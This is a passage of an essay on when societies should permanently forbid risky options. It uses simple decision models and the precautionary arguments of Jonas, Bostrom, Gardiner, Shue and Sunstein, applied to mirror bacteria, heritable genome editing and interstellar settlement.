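| Moderate loss, with guards, ten times slower | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5 | 0.002 | −1.36 |

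In the third row, people slow everything down tenfold. The average wait before somebody uses the option grows from about 91 years to about 909, but ten endings in eleven are still good, and V does not change. If guarding is free, delay helps only if it improves the ratio of g to h, for instance because people spend the extra time on safety. If guarding costs something, slowing both chances equally makes matters worse, because society pays the guards for longer and then faces the same gamble. The added cost can make an option that was worth keeping worth closing.

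### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out learning. Real people could keep an option open while they studied it, then close it if it looked too dangerous, and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry result shows that this freedom can be worth a lot. Adding learning to the model would favour keeping the option open, provided that people learned enough before the first disaster.

The model also leaves out discounting, which means giving less weight to later events. Since benefits and losses shrink together, discounting never changes whether V is positive or negative. But it gives delay a value of its own. At a discount rate of 1% a year, slowing the large-loss case tenfold improves V from −0.48 to −0.09, because the disaster probably comes later. That is a real improvement only if a disaster matters less when it happens to later generations.

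The treatment of closing a path is even cruder. A real ban costs money, may need policing that carries its own dangers, and stops some people more effectively than others. Suppose a ban on the moderate-loss option deters most careful users but only half of the reckless ones, so that g falls to 0.1% and h to 0.05%. One ending in three is now a disaster, and the option is worth −1 under the ban, compared with 0.45 without it. An incomplete ban does give people time, but unless they use it to close the gaps, the ban can leave them worse off than no ban.

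Closing an option isn't always worth 0 either. The forbidden technology might have protected people against some other danger, in which case the comparison should give closing it a negative value. The model also takes the loss L as given, but when the loss is the whole human future, deciding what value to give L is most of the problem. The ethical arguments for closing options are largely about how to do that.

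### Jonas and the stake no one may wager

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics had dealt with acts whose effects were close at hand and easy to foresee. Modern technology has given people the power to change the whole planet and human nature itself, and that power has grown faster than their ability to predict the results. He concluded that no one may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". According to *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he wanted people to practise a "heuristics of fear", forecasting the worst effects of a new technology vividly enough to feel them and acting before they happened.

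Jonas would have people act on a prophecy of disaster over an equally well-founded prophecy of bliss, though he didn't claim that the disaster is more probable. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, the political theorist Matthew Rendall (2017) illustrates the reasoning with fire insurance. One adviser puts the chance that a house will burn down this year at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. The owner thinks the first is more likely to be right, by 60% to 40%. A $200 policy would provide a payout worth $500,000 to her. If she trusted the first adviser completely, the policy would be worth $50 and she should decline it. Weighting both advisers by their credibility makes it worth about $230, so she should buy it even though she believes she will probably waste the money.

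Critics had asked how anyone could owe duties to people who do not exist and so have no rights. Jonas pointed to parents, whose duty to a newborn child doesn't depend on anything the child can claim or give back. He also thought that if people lost their dignity and didn't complain about it, their silence would be the worst accusation of all.

The most damaging objection is that Jonas treated the loss of humanity as potentially infinite, and infinite losses make every choice look equally bad. Burning fossil fuels might destroy civilisation, but sharp cuts in emissions might conceivably cause a depression, militarist governments and a nuclear war. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, is infinitely bad, so the rule forbids both policies. Rendall answers that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, which means that probabilities matter again. With most acts, people have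 no more reason to fear acting than not acting. With a few, such as nuclear war and high emissions, they understand how the disaster would come about and have good evidence that one course is more dangerous. Rendall would forbid those few gambles without a fresh calculation each time, so that nobody takes them lightly.

His repair makes the ban workable, but someone must now judge which dangers it covers, and Jonas's own list was long. It included nuclear reactors, and the "essence of man" could cover almost any large change in how people live. Jonas also wondered whether preventing ecological collapse might require a benign tyranny or a noble lie to the public, and some readers have called him an eco-authoritarian for it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, defends him by reading those passages as further warnings, meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily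 while they still can.

### Inventions nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what happens if people keep taking gambles like the one Jonas wanted to forbid. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

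His example is the atom bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Students would have worked it out sooner or later. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries after the first few cities were destroyed, but many people would already have died.

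Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably solve the hardest problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

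People who don't want destruction could still cause it. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects a saving of less than 1% could tempt that many people. Better morals also wouldn't help much against the glass-and-battery bomb. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use such a weapon would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because for many such weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause devastation.

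Bostrom opposes ending all invention, because that would take something close to a worldwide halt in creative activity and, if it worked, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bombs easier to produce and, at best, make nuclear power slightly cheaper. In the model, B is small and L is very large for this work. More broadly, he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which means raising g relative to h.

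The urn is a poor argument for closing options in advance if nobody can tell what colour a ball is before drawing it. Before 1933 nobody could have known to forbid nuclear chain reactions, and a ban on physics in general would have been absurd. Once somebody has made the discovery, a ban may come too late. Bostrom acknowledges this difficulty and gives the balls textures that offer some clue to their colour. The case for acting early then depends on how good the clues are. They are good for mirror life, because biologists can explain, before anyone has made the organism, why immune systems might fail against it. For a black ball that comes as a complete surprise, Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance, and he largely sets aside the objections to both. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to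 be confident that it is false.

### Joy's relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed something broader in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 *Wired* essay. He called it relinquishment, and it meant giving up developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and huge factories, but he expected these technologies to need mainly knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. He feared that a single accident or angry person could then do unlimited damage.

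Joy's precedent was the United States giving up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. In his account, American leaders realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy for others to copy. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed. He thought that relinquishing the new technologies would need verification similar to that for these weapons, and scientists willing to refuse dangerous work and report it.

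The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known reply. He accepted narrow bans on particular dangerous projects, but argued that broad relinquishment would deprive people of cures and wealth, would be impossible to enforce without a totalitarian state, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. Joy's precedent partly supports Kurzweil. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, as in the leaky ban described above, in which only the careful stop. The convention may still have been worth having, because it made the weapons disreputable and many states never tried to build them. Kurzweil's objection is strongest where the same knowledge produces both the cure and the weapon, since a ban then gives up a large B along with the L. Weapons programmes were easier to renounce because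 they offered little besides the weapons.

### Staying on Earth

The political scientist Daniel Deudney applies similar reasoning to space settlement. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. Many people regard it as humanity's best insurance, because no single disaster could reach every settlement. Deudney counts long-range nuclear missiles, which travel through space, among the main results of space technology so far. Anyone who learns to push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Settlements on other worlds would develop their own politics and eventually, perhaps, their own biology, and he expects them to come into conflict with the Earth and with one another. He would keep the satellites and the science that help people look after their own planet, but give up colonisation.

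Deudney's critics can fairly answer that staying has risks too. A single pandemic or war could wipe out a humanity confined to one planet, and the Earth will not be habitable forever. How much this weakens his argument depends on timing. A settlement protects humanity only once it can survive without supplies from Earth, which may take centuries, whereas the ability to redirect asteroids could arrive much sooner. As long as the danger comes before the protection, his case for waiting is fairly strong. His case for never going is weaker, because staying limits humanity's future to the Earth's remaining lifetime, and the rivalries he fears depend on political conditions that might change. Postponing settlement until those conditions change would meet most of his concerns.

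### The argument from the worst outcomes

Deudney, like most writers on existential risk, focuses on preventing the loss of humanity or of its freedom. People who worry about s-risks think a future full of suffering could be much worse than extinction. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik argues that spreading through space would be more likely to increase suffering than to reduce it. Settlers might, for example, take wild animals with them or run computer simulations detailed enough to contain minds that suffer.

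People who give priority to preventing suffering therefore have a further reason to close options, and they may want to close different ones. A technology that could never kill everyone might still let a tyrant rule for ever, or let someone create suffering minds in enormous numbers. In the model, the moderate-loss option, with L = 5, was worth keeping. But if the loss consists of suffering, and someone counts suffering three times as heavily as an equal amount of happiness, L becomes 15 and the option should be closed.

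The argument has trouble with extreme weightings. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering in effect sets B at 0 unless the option also prevents suffering. The condition gB > hL + c can then never hold, so every option with any chance of causing such suffering must be ruled out, including having children and humanity's survival. Because this principle excludes nearly everything, it doesn't help people choose what to rule out. Most people who worry about these outcomes hold a more moderate view, in which happiness still counts and the likelihood of each outcome matters. Their argument then depends on how probable the worst futures are, and there is little evidence about that.

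Even the moderate view conflicts with the wish to leave later people free. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares argues that a small group may have to act to stop advanced AI from destroying humanity, but should then leave the larger choices to some process that allows moral growth, without locking in anyone's present values, including its own. A reader who strongly endorsed the essay could not resolve one problem. If later people are free to choose, they could choose torture, but ending suffering for good would impose one generation's view on everyone who came later. The reader most dreaded being offered a button that would abolish suffering but also lock in the reader's own opinions about what a good life is.

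## Which options should be closed?

The simplest rule for deciding which options to close would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe, and some official statements come close to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak version and a strong one. Under the weak version, from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It removes uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't require action. The strong version came from about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. They wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect aren't fully established, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

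The strong version forbids too much, because almost any act or omission might be catastrophic. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine. The rule forbids the research because the virus might escape, but it also forbids stopping the research because, without a vaccine, a natural outbreak might kill millions. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help, because the people who propose a ban can't prove it harmless either.

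In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) gives real examples of the same difficulty. Eliminating the worst case in every possible pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely, and eliminating it for genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. He also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards of unknown probability. If guarding against each one cost 1% of national income, guarding against 100 would use all of it.

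### When the worst case should decide

Philosophers have tried to rescue the idea by specifying when the worst case should matter most. They start from maximin, a decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, it selects the option a that maximises min u(a, s), where u is the value of an outcome and s ranges over the ways the world might turn out. The rule needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

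| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Second option | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin picks the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If p is the chance of scenario 1, the first option is worth 6 + p on average and the second is worth 5 + 10p, so the second is better whenever p is above one in nine. Choosing by maximin in effect assumes that the good scenario is unlikely, even if nobody has reason to think so.

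John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into what he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. It tells people to avoid the worst case when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
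3. The options they would reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or is shot. In the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. The extra $50 is trivial and being shot is unacceptable, so the second gamble is the sensible choice. If the player knew that the first gamble almost always paid out, the answer might change.

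One complaint is that the principle is trivial. Sunstein says that of course people should pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. Disputes arise when precaution is expensive. Gardiner thought climate change met the second condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible, since cutting emissions as much as maximin requires would probably cause much higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty.

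This triviality is partly an advantage, because a ban that may last for centuries should cover things that are easy to give up. But people misjudge what is easy to give up. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met his conditions, and in 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date.

Another problem is that the first condition, unknown probabilities, may rarely be met. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, argued that people always have probabilities, because their choices reveal how likely they think things are. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and nobody should base policy on those. But he concedes that complete uncertainty is rare. Officials can often say that a risk lies between, say, 1% and 5%, and Gardiner's principle,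 read strictly, would then no longer apply. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests that precaution is better based on giving extra weight to worse outcomes than on a dislike of unknown odds. People who reason that way can stay cautious even after somebody estimates the probabilities.

The cautious option isn't always clear. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

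| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, while a rival rule, minimax regret, recommends adding the chemical. Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The difference matters a great deal for bans, since maximin ignores how much good a mistaken ban would prevent.

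### Knowing how the disaster would happen

Gardiner's fourth condition, that a threat be realistic, is vague. Other writers have similar requirements under other names, as the philosopher Jeroen Hopster points out. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson, for example, borrow the legal principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The most definite test comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who calls part of it his "anti-paranoia requirement". Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, holds that people must act promptly and vigorously when three things are true:

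- The possible losses are massive.
- The losses have reached what he calls threshold likelihood. Scientists understand well the mechanism that would cause them, and the conditions for that mechanism to operate are accumulating.
- Prevention does not cost too much.

Deciding to close an option doesn't require a figure for the probability of such a loss. Shue stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily small, and he thinks the only acceptable one is as close to zero as people can get at a bearable cost.

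Shue's main example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider its collapse likely in this century. Research published in 2014, which Shue cites, found that the collapse was already irreversible, though it would probably take another two or three centuries. In his account, the last chance to prevent it had passed before most people knew of the danger. This gives Shue a reason for acting under uncertainty that Gardiner's gambles lack, because someone who waits for better information may get it only after the choice is gone.

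Shue also asks for larger sacrifices than Gardiner does. Gardiner's principle applies when people care little about what they give up. Shue would have people continue prevention until the cost of doing more becomes "inordinate", even if they care a good deal about what they give up. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell Nichols would leave cost out of the principle and consider it when deciding how to carry the principle out. Shue includes cost because he wants conditions that together are enough to make action a duty.

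His conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an option that fails the test might still deserve a ban for some other reason. The duty also lapses if people find compelling evidence that the probability is low after all. The argument therefore supports a conditional prohibition, and a permanent one would need a further argument.

### What a ban gives up

Sunstein proposed his own principles in the 2000s. He argued that people facing an irreversible loss of uncertain likelihood should pay the option value to stay flexible, as in the redwood forest. He also supported special measures against catastrophic worst cases, even when people cannot judge their probability, provided that they also consider the costs and dangers of those measures. He has since become more explicit about the limits. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule terrible for regulation in general but attractive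 in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

In his 2024 essay, Sunstein says the choice depends largely on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by guarding against it. He thinks officials can often estimate both roughly, even without probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large. If the two figures were reversed, the case for a ban would be strong.

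A ban is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is greater than C/L, where C is the value of the benefits lost to the ban and L is the loss the disaster would cause. To use invented numbers, suppose that making mirror bacteria would be worth $10 billion more than the best alternative way of getting the same products, and that the disaster would kill a billion people. Even at $1 million a life, L is $1,000 trillion, so the ban is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above one in 100,000. Nobody can measure that chance, but someone who takes the biological argument seriously will struggle to put it that low.

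The method fails when both the harm and the benefit could be anything from zero to enormous. Sunstein admits that he has no solution for such cases, and he begins the essay by half-jokingly asking decision theorists for help.

### Six questions

*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that sensible precaution is many different practices, such as those used in navigation, and that nobody can rank them on a single scale from weak to strong. If so, a list of questions will be more useful than another formula.

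1. How bad is the worst realistic outcome, and could anyone undo it? Gardiner, Shue and Sunstein all ask how bad it is. The emphasis on irreversibility comes from Shue and Sunstein.
2. How well do people understand the way it would come about? This is Shue's question, and a stricter form of Gardiner's demand for realism.
3. Do people with very different moral views agree that the outcome would be bad? None of the three asks this. It follows from Williams's argument about moral error, since a ban that rests on one period's morality is the kind that later people are most likely to regret.
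4. What do people lose by giving the option up? All three ask, but they tolerate different losses.
5. Is there a safer way to get most of the benefit? Elster limited maximin to choices in which the alternatives had equally good best outcomes, and the Wingspread statement calls for a study of all the alternatives. Sunstein would reject an option with a large downside if another offers about the same upside without it.
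6. Can lawmakers draw a narrow boundary around the option, and can anyone check that people respect it? None of the three makes this a condition. But as the earlier model of a leaky ban showed, a prohibition that stops mainly careful people can be worse than none.

How much each answer matters depends on the others. If the outcome is mild or easy to put right, there is little reason to ask the other questions. A poorly understood danger may justify banning an option that is nearly worthless, but not one that is very valuable. The last question is about whether a ban would work, so a good answer to it is never a reason to ban something harmless.

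### Mirror life

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Opinion changed in December 2024, when Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published their warning in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. The group included people at the forefront of synthetic biology and mirror-image chemistry, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

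Adamala and her colleagues based the warning largely on existing experiments and established biology. A mirror bacterium could feed on fewer of the nutrients around it than an ordinary bacterium could, but they concluded that a sufficiently robust one might thrive anyway because so little would keep it in check.

The argument has gaps. The Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers thought a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might help it evade immune defences, but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

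By Shue's standard, scientists understand the mechanism well in outline but have not confirmed it. His other requirement, that the conditions be accumulating, is fairly clearly met. Researchers have already made mirror proteins and mirror carbohydrates, which the American Association of Immunologists distinguishes from mirror life (AAI, 2025). Kalra and colleagues add that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that experts expect this to be possible within the next few decades.

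Official bodies have mostly sided with the warning. The conference statement and UNESCO's recommendation of a moratorium came first. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the non-profit Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Biologists, biosecurity specialists and regulators met again in Singapore in September 2026.

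By then hardly any scientists defended creating a mirror organism. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, had told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" thought it a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) adds in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing it is nonetheless proving harder than one might expect. The main dispute is over how much other research a ban should cover.

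Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to react against them. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fears about mirror organisms should not stop research on these molecules. The Straits Times article also recommends keeping useful mirror molecules legal, while limiting work aimed at mirror life and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Other scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome.

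A ban that covers only the living cell gives up almost nothing of value and is easy to understand. But it forbids only the last step, so laboratories could lawfully come very close to making one, and inspectors would have little time to react. A ban that applies earlier leaves a wider safety margin but takes away tools that might produce better medicines, and the scientists who lose those tools may stop supporting it. A sensible compromise would forbid the cell and require review of any work that brings laboratories much closer to making it, without forbidding the molecules.

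Checking compliance is the weakest part of the case. Kalra and colleagues point out that the materials and skills are spread around the world. Some people might go ahead because they reject the warning, believe they can control the organism, or think they can use it as a weapon. The report therefore recommends open research and shared risk assessments, on the grounds that secrecy would be impractical and make rivals suspicious. It recommends medical countermeasures only as a fallback.

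Moral agreement against creating mirror bacteria is unusually broad. A mirror bacterium that spread could harm people, animals and plants, so someone who cares about human rights, total happiness, the natural world or God's creation has a reason to oppose creating one. Even people who think a peaceful end to humanity would be no tragedy have no reason to want it to end through infection.

### Editing genes that children inherit

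Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Almost everyone in the field condemned him. The procedure was unproven, and since only the father had the virus, doctors already had a safer way to keep him from passing it on.

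The following March, Eric Lander and 17 colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, which they said was not a permanent ban. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, nobody would use heritable editing to start a pregnancy. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, weighed the medical and ethical case openly and found broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research would continue, as would the editing of body cells that patients do not pass on to their children. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the editing technique, argued later in 2019 that moratoria were no longer strong enough and called for regulation. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium.

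Some countries already have something closer to a permanent ban. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, with no end date. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions.

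The kind of ban that makes sense depends on the reason for it. A moratorium or a conditional prohibition suits the worry that editing sometimes changes the wrong part of the genome, or changes only some of an embryo's cells, because that worry disappears once the technique is reliable. Better technique does not address the objection that nobody should design a person who cannot consent, so opponents who hold that view can reasonably ask for a ban with no end date. Fears about inequality fall somewhere in between, because they depend on who could afford the treatment and what people used it for.

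A permanent ban would settle the debate over these deeper objections while people still disagree sharply about them. In 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded that heritable editing could be morally acceptable if it served the future person's welfare and did not worsen social division. Some disability advocates think the practice would devalue people who live with the conditions it removes. Jonas, who thought no one had the right to gamble with the essence of humanity, would presumably have opposed it.

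The harm from heritable editing is also smaller and easier to contain than it sounds. It is irreversible for an injured child, but a family that knew about the harmful edit could use embryo testing to avoid passing it on. Editing would threaten humanity as a whole only if a very large number of people adopted the same harmful edit before anyone noticed the mistake.

For most couples, embryo testing is also a safer alternative to editing. If both parents carry one copy of the gene for a recessive disease, which appears only in people with two copies, on average three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and doctors can test the embryos and choose one of these. Editing has an advantage only in rare cases, such as when both parents have the disease and every embryo would have it too. For those couples, editing may be the only way to have a healthy child who is genetically related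 to them both.

### Settlement beyond the solar system

The worst outcomes of interstellar settlement could be worse than anything a bacterium could do. Tyranny or suffering might spread to many worlds, and distance would make them almost impossible to correct, since even a message to the nearest star takes over four years. In Shue's terms, the possible loss is massive, but the mechanism is speculative because nobody has seen a settlement around another star or knows how its inhabitants would govern themselves.

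Permanently giving up interstellar settlement would also lose an enormous amount of value on many moral views. Suppose a good interstellar future is worth 100, a future confined to the solar system is worth 1, and a bad interstellar future is worth 0. A permanent ban is then better only if the chance of a bad future is above 99%. If the bad future is instead worth −100, the ban is better once that chance is above 49.5%. People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about the ban because they give different weight to suffering.

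Settling other parts of the solar system first would be a partial substitute. It would protect humanity against a disaster confined to Earth and keep people close enough to talk to one another, but it would provide only a tiny fraction of the resources. The boundary would be easy to define, because a ship either leaves the solar system or it doesn't. A large expedition would probably be visible for years during construction, but a small automated probe might not be, and it would be hard to recall after launch.

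Nearly all of this counts against a permanent ban. A delay has much smaller downsides, which is why most of the proposals for space are for temporary limits.

### Where the tests disagree

| Question | Mirror bacteria | Interstellar settlement | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic outcome | Mass death and ecological collapse, with no known way to remove the organism | Tyranny or suffering on many worlds, beyond anyone's reach | Permanent injury to children; families could limit the spread |
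| Understanding of the mechanism | Good in outline, never observed | Poor | Good for medical harm, poor for social harm |
| Moral agreement | Very broad | Weak | Broad about present safety, weak about later use |
| Loss from giving it up | Small | Possibly most of the future's value | Small for most couples, large for a few |
| Safer substitute | Chemical synthesis of the useful molecules | Settlement within the solar system, in part | Embryo testing in most cases |
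| Boundary | Clear at the living cell, hard to police | Clear, and visible for large expeditions | Clear at the start of a pregnancy, though a clinic could hide one |
| Gardiner's principle | Supports a ban | Does not support a permanent ban | Unclear, because a few families care greatly about the gain |
| Shue's conditions | Mostly met | Not met | Not met, because the loss is not massive |
| Sunstein's two questions | Favour a ban | Favour keeping the option | Favour caution now and review later |
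| Best fit | Conditional prohibition, with a very demanding condition | At most a temporary limit | Moratorium or conditional prohibition |

The tests give the same answer about mirror bacteria because making them has so little value. If making them would bring a benefit of 1 when they are safe and a loss of 1,000 when they aren't, and a ban is worth 0 either way, the ban is the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret. The most anyone could regret about the ban is missing the benefit of 1. Even someone who doubts the immunology can support the ban, unless they think the risk is extremely low.

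The two rules give different answers about interstellar settlement. Suppose a good interstellar future is worth 100, a bad one −50, and staying in the solar system 1. Maximin favors staying, because the worst outcome of staying is 1 and the worst outcome of going is −50. Minimax regret favors going, because staying could mean missing a gain of 99, while going could leave people 51 worse off than staying. Gardiner's second condition for using maximin isn't met here, because most people would care about missing a gain of 99. The same condition makes superintelligence a harder case than mirror life, because supporters of superintelligence expect enormous benefits.

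The tests also give different results for genome editing, but for another reason. A ban is fairly cheap, clear and easy to explain, so it looks attractive on the later questions in the list. But under Shue's test there is no duty to impose one, because a few clinics could not cause a massive loss. The case for restriction comes from ordinary medical ethics. Doctors should not try a dangerous procedure on a child when a safer one would do. That reason applies only while the procedure is dangerous and the safer one is available.

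The substitutes for a technology can change too. When Elster discussed nuclear power in 1983, he dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". He was comparing the dangers of nuclear power with alternatives whose future he could not see. A ban on mirror bacteria relies on a similar comparison with chemical synthesis, but the error would have to be far larger to undermine the case for a ban. Even if synthesis turned out much worse than expected, the ban would deprive patients of some drugs, while mirror bacteria could destroy a large part of life on Earth.

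## What if the prohibition is itself the mistake?

People would lose little if a ban on mirror bacteria turned out to be unnecessary, but they could lose far more from a mistaken ban on something more valuable, and they might be unable to lift it once they noticed the mistake. Critics of permanent prohibition also deny that people alive today have any right to bind later generations. Some fear that a ban strict enough to last forever would need an enforcer more dangerous than anything the ban forbade.

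### A future that never arrives

In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds. Humanity might die out. It might develop every important technology and then ruin itself, or use that power to build a future that is irreparably bad. The fourth kind, permanent stagnation, can happen without a disaster. People survive, perhaps in comfort, but never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. Civilisation might collapse for good, repeatedly collapse and recover, or level off.

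Bostrom counts a permanent end to progress as a catastrophe, even if people live comfortably, because of all the lives that would never be lived. A population of a billion on Earth would live 10¹⁸ years in total over a billion years. His low estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is about 10³⁴ years, or ten thousand trillion times as many. By that measure, a world that made itself safe by giving up all further progress would lose almost as much as one that died out.

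How bad the plateau would be depends on ethics as much as on physics. Tomasik, who expects settling space to increase suffering, could well prefer the plateau. People who care only about those who will exist anyway won't count the missing lives as a loss, though they should still care if stagnation leaves the people on the plateau poor or ill.

A single narrow ban is unlikely to cause permanent stagnation, because people can usually get the same benefits in other ways. The danger is greater when many other technologies depend on the forbidden one, or when a society forbids so much that it stops inventing.

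How much this should worry someone who proposes a ban depends on whether later people could correct it. Let p be the chance that leaving an option open destroys the whole future. Let f be the share of the future's value that people would lose by never using the option, and r the chance that they lift the ban once they can use it safely. Leaving the option open loses p on average and banning it loses f(1 − r), so the ban is better when

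f(1 − r) < p.

If the risk is 5% and never using the option would lose 20% of the future's value, a ban that nobody can lift loses four times as much as it saves. With the same numbers, a ban is worth having if the chance of lifting it is above 75%. For mirror bacteria, never using the option would lose so little that the chance of lifting the ban hardly matters.

Delay does much less harm than permanent loss. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify putting off settling space by more than ten million years. Neither the patient in his surgery comparison nor anyone alive today could wait that long. But for those who take the longest view, this objection applies almost entirely to permanent bans.

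### May the living bind the unborn?

A ban that did more good than harm might still wrong the people it bound. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", which means that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright. If a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of nations. If Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the rent in France, he argued, the French of 1789 would not have had to hand their country to the Genoese.

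Jefferson used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long an obligation could last. He calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Most of those who had agreed to a debt would then be dead, so he held that the debt lapsed, as did every law and constitution. The term would be longer now, about 30 years if every adult lived to 80.

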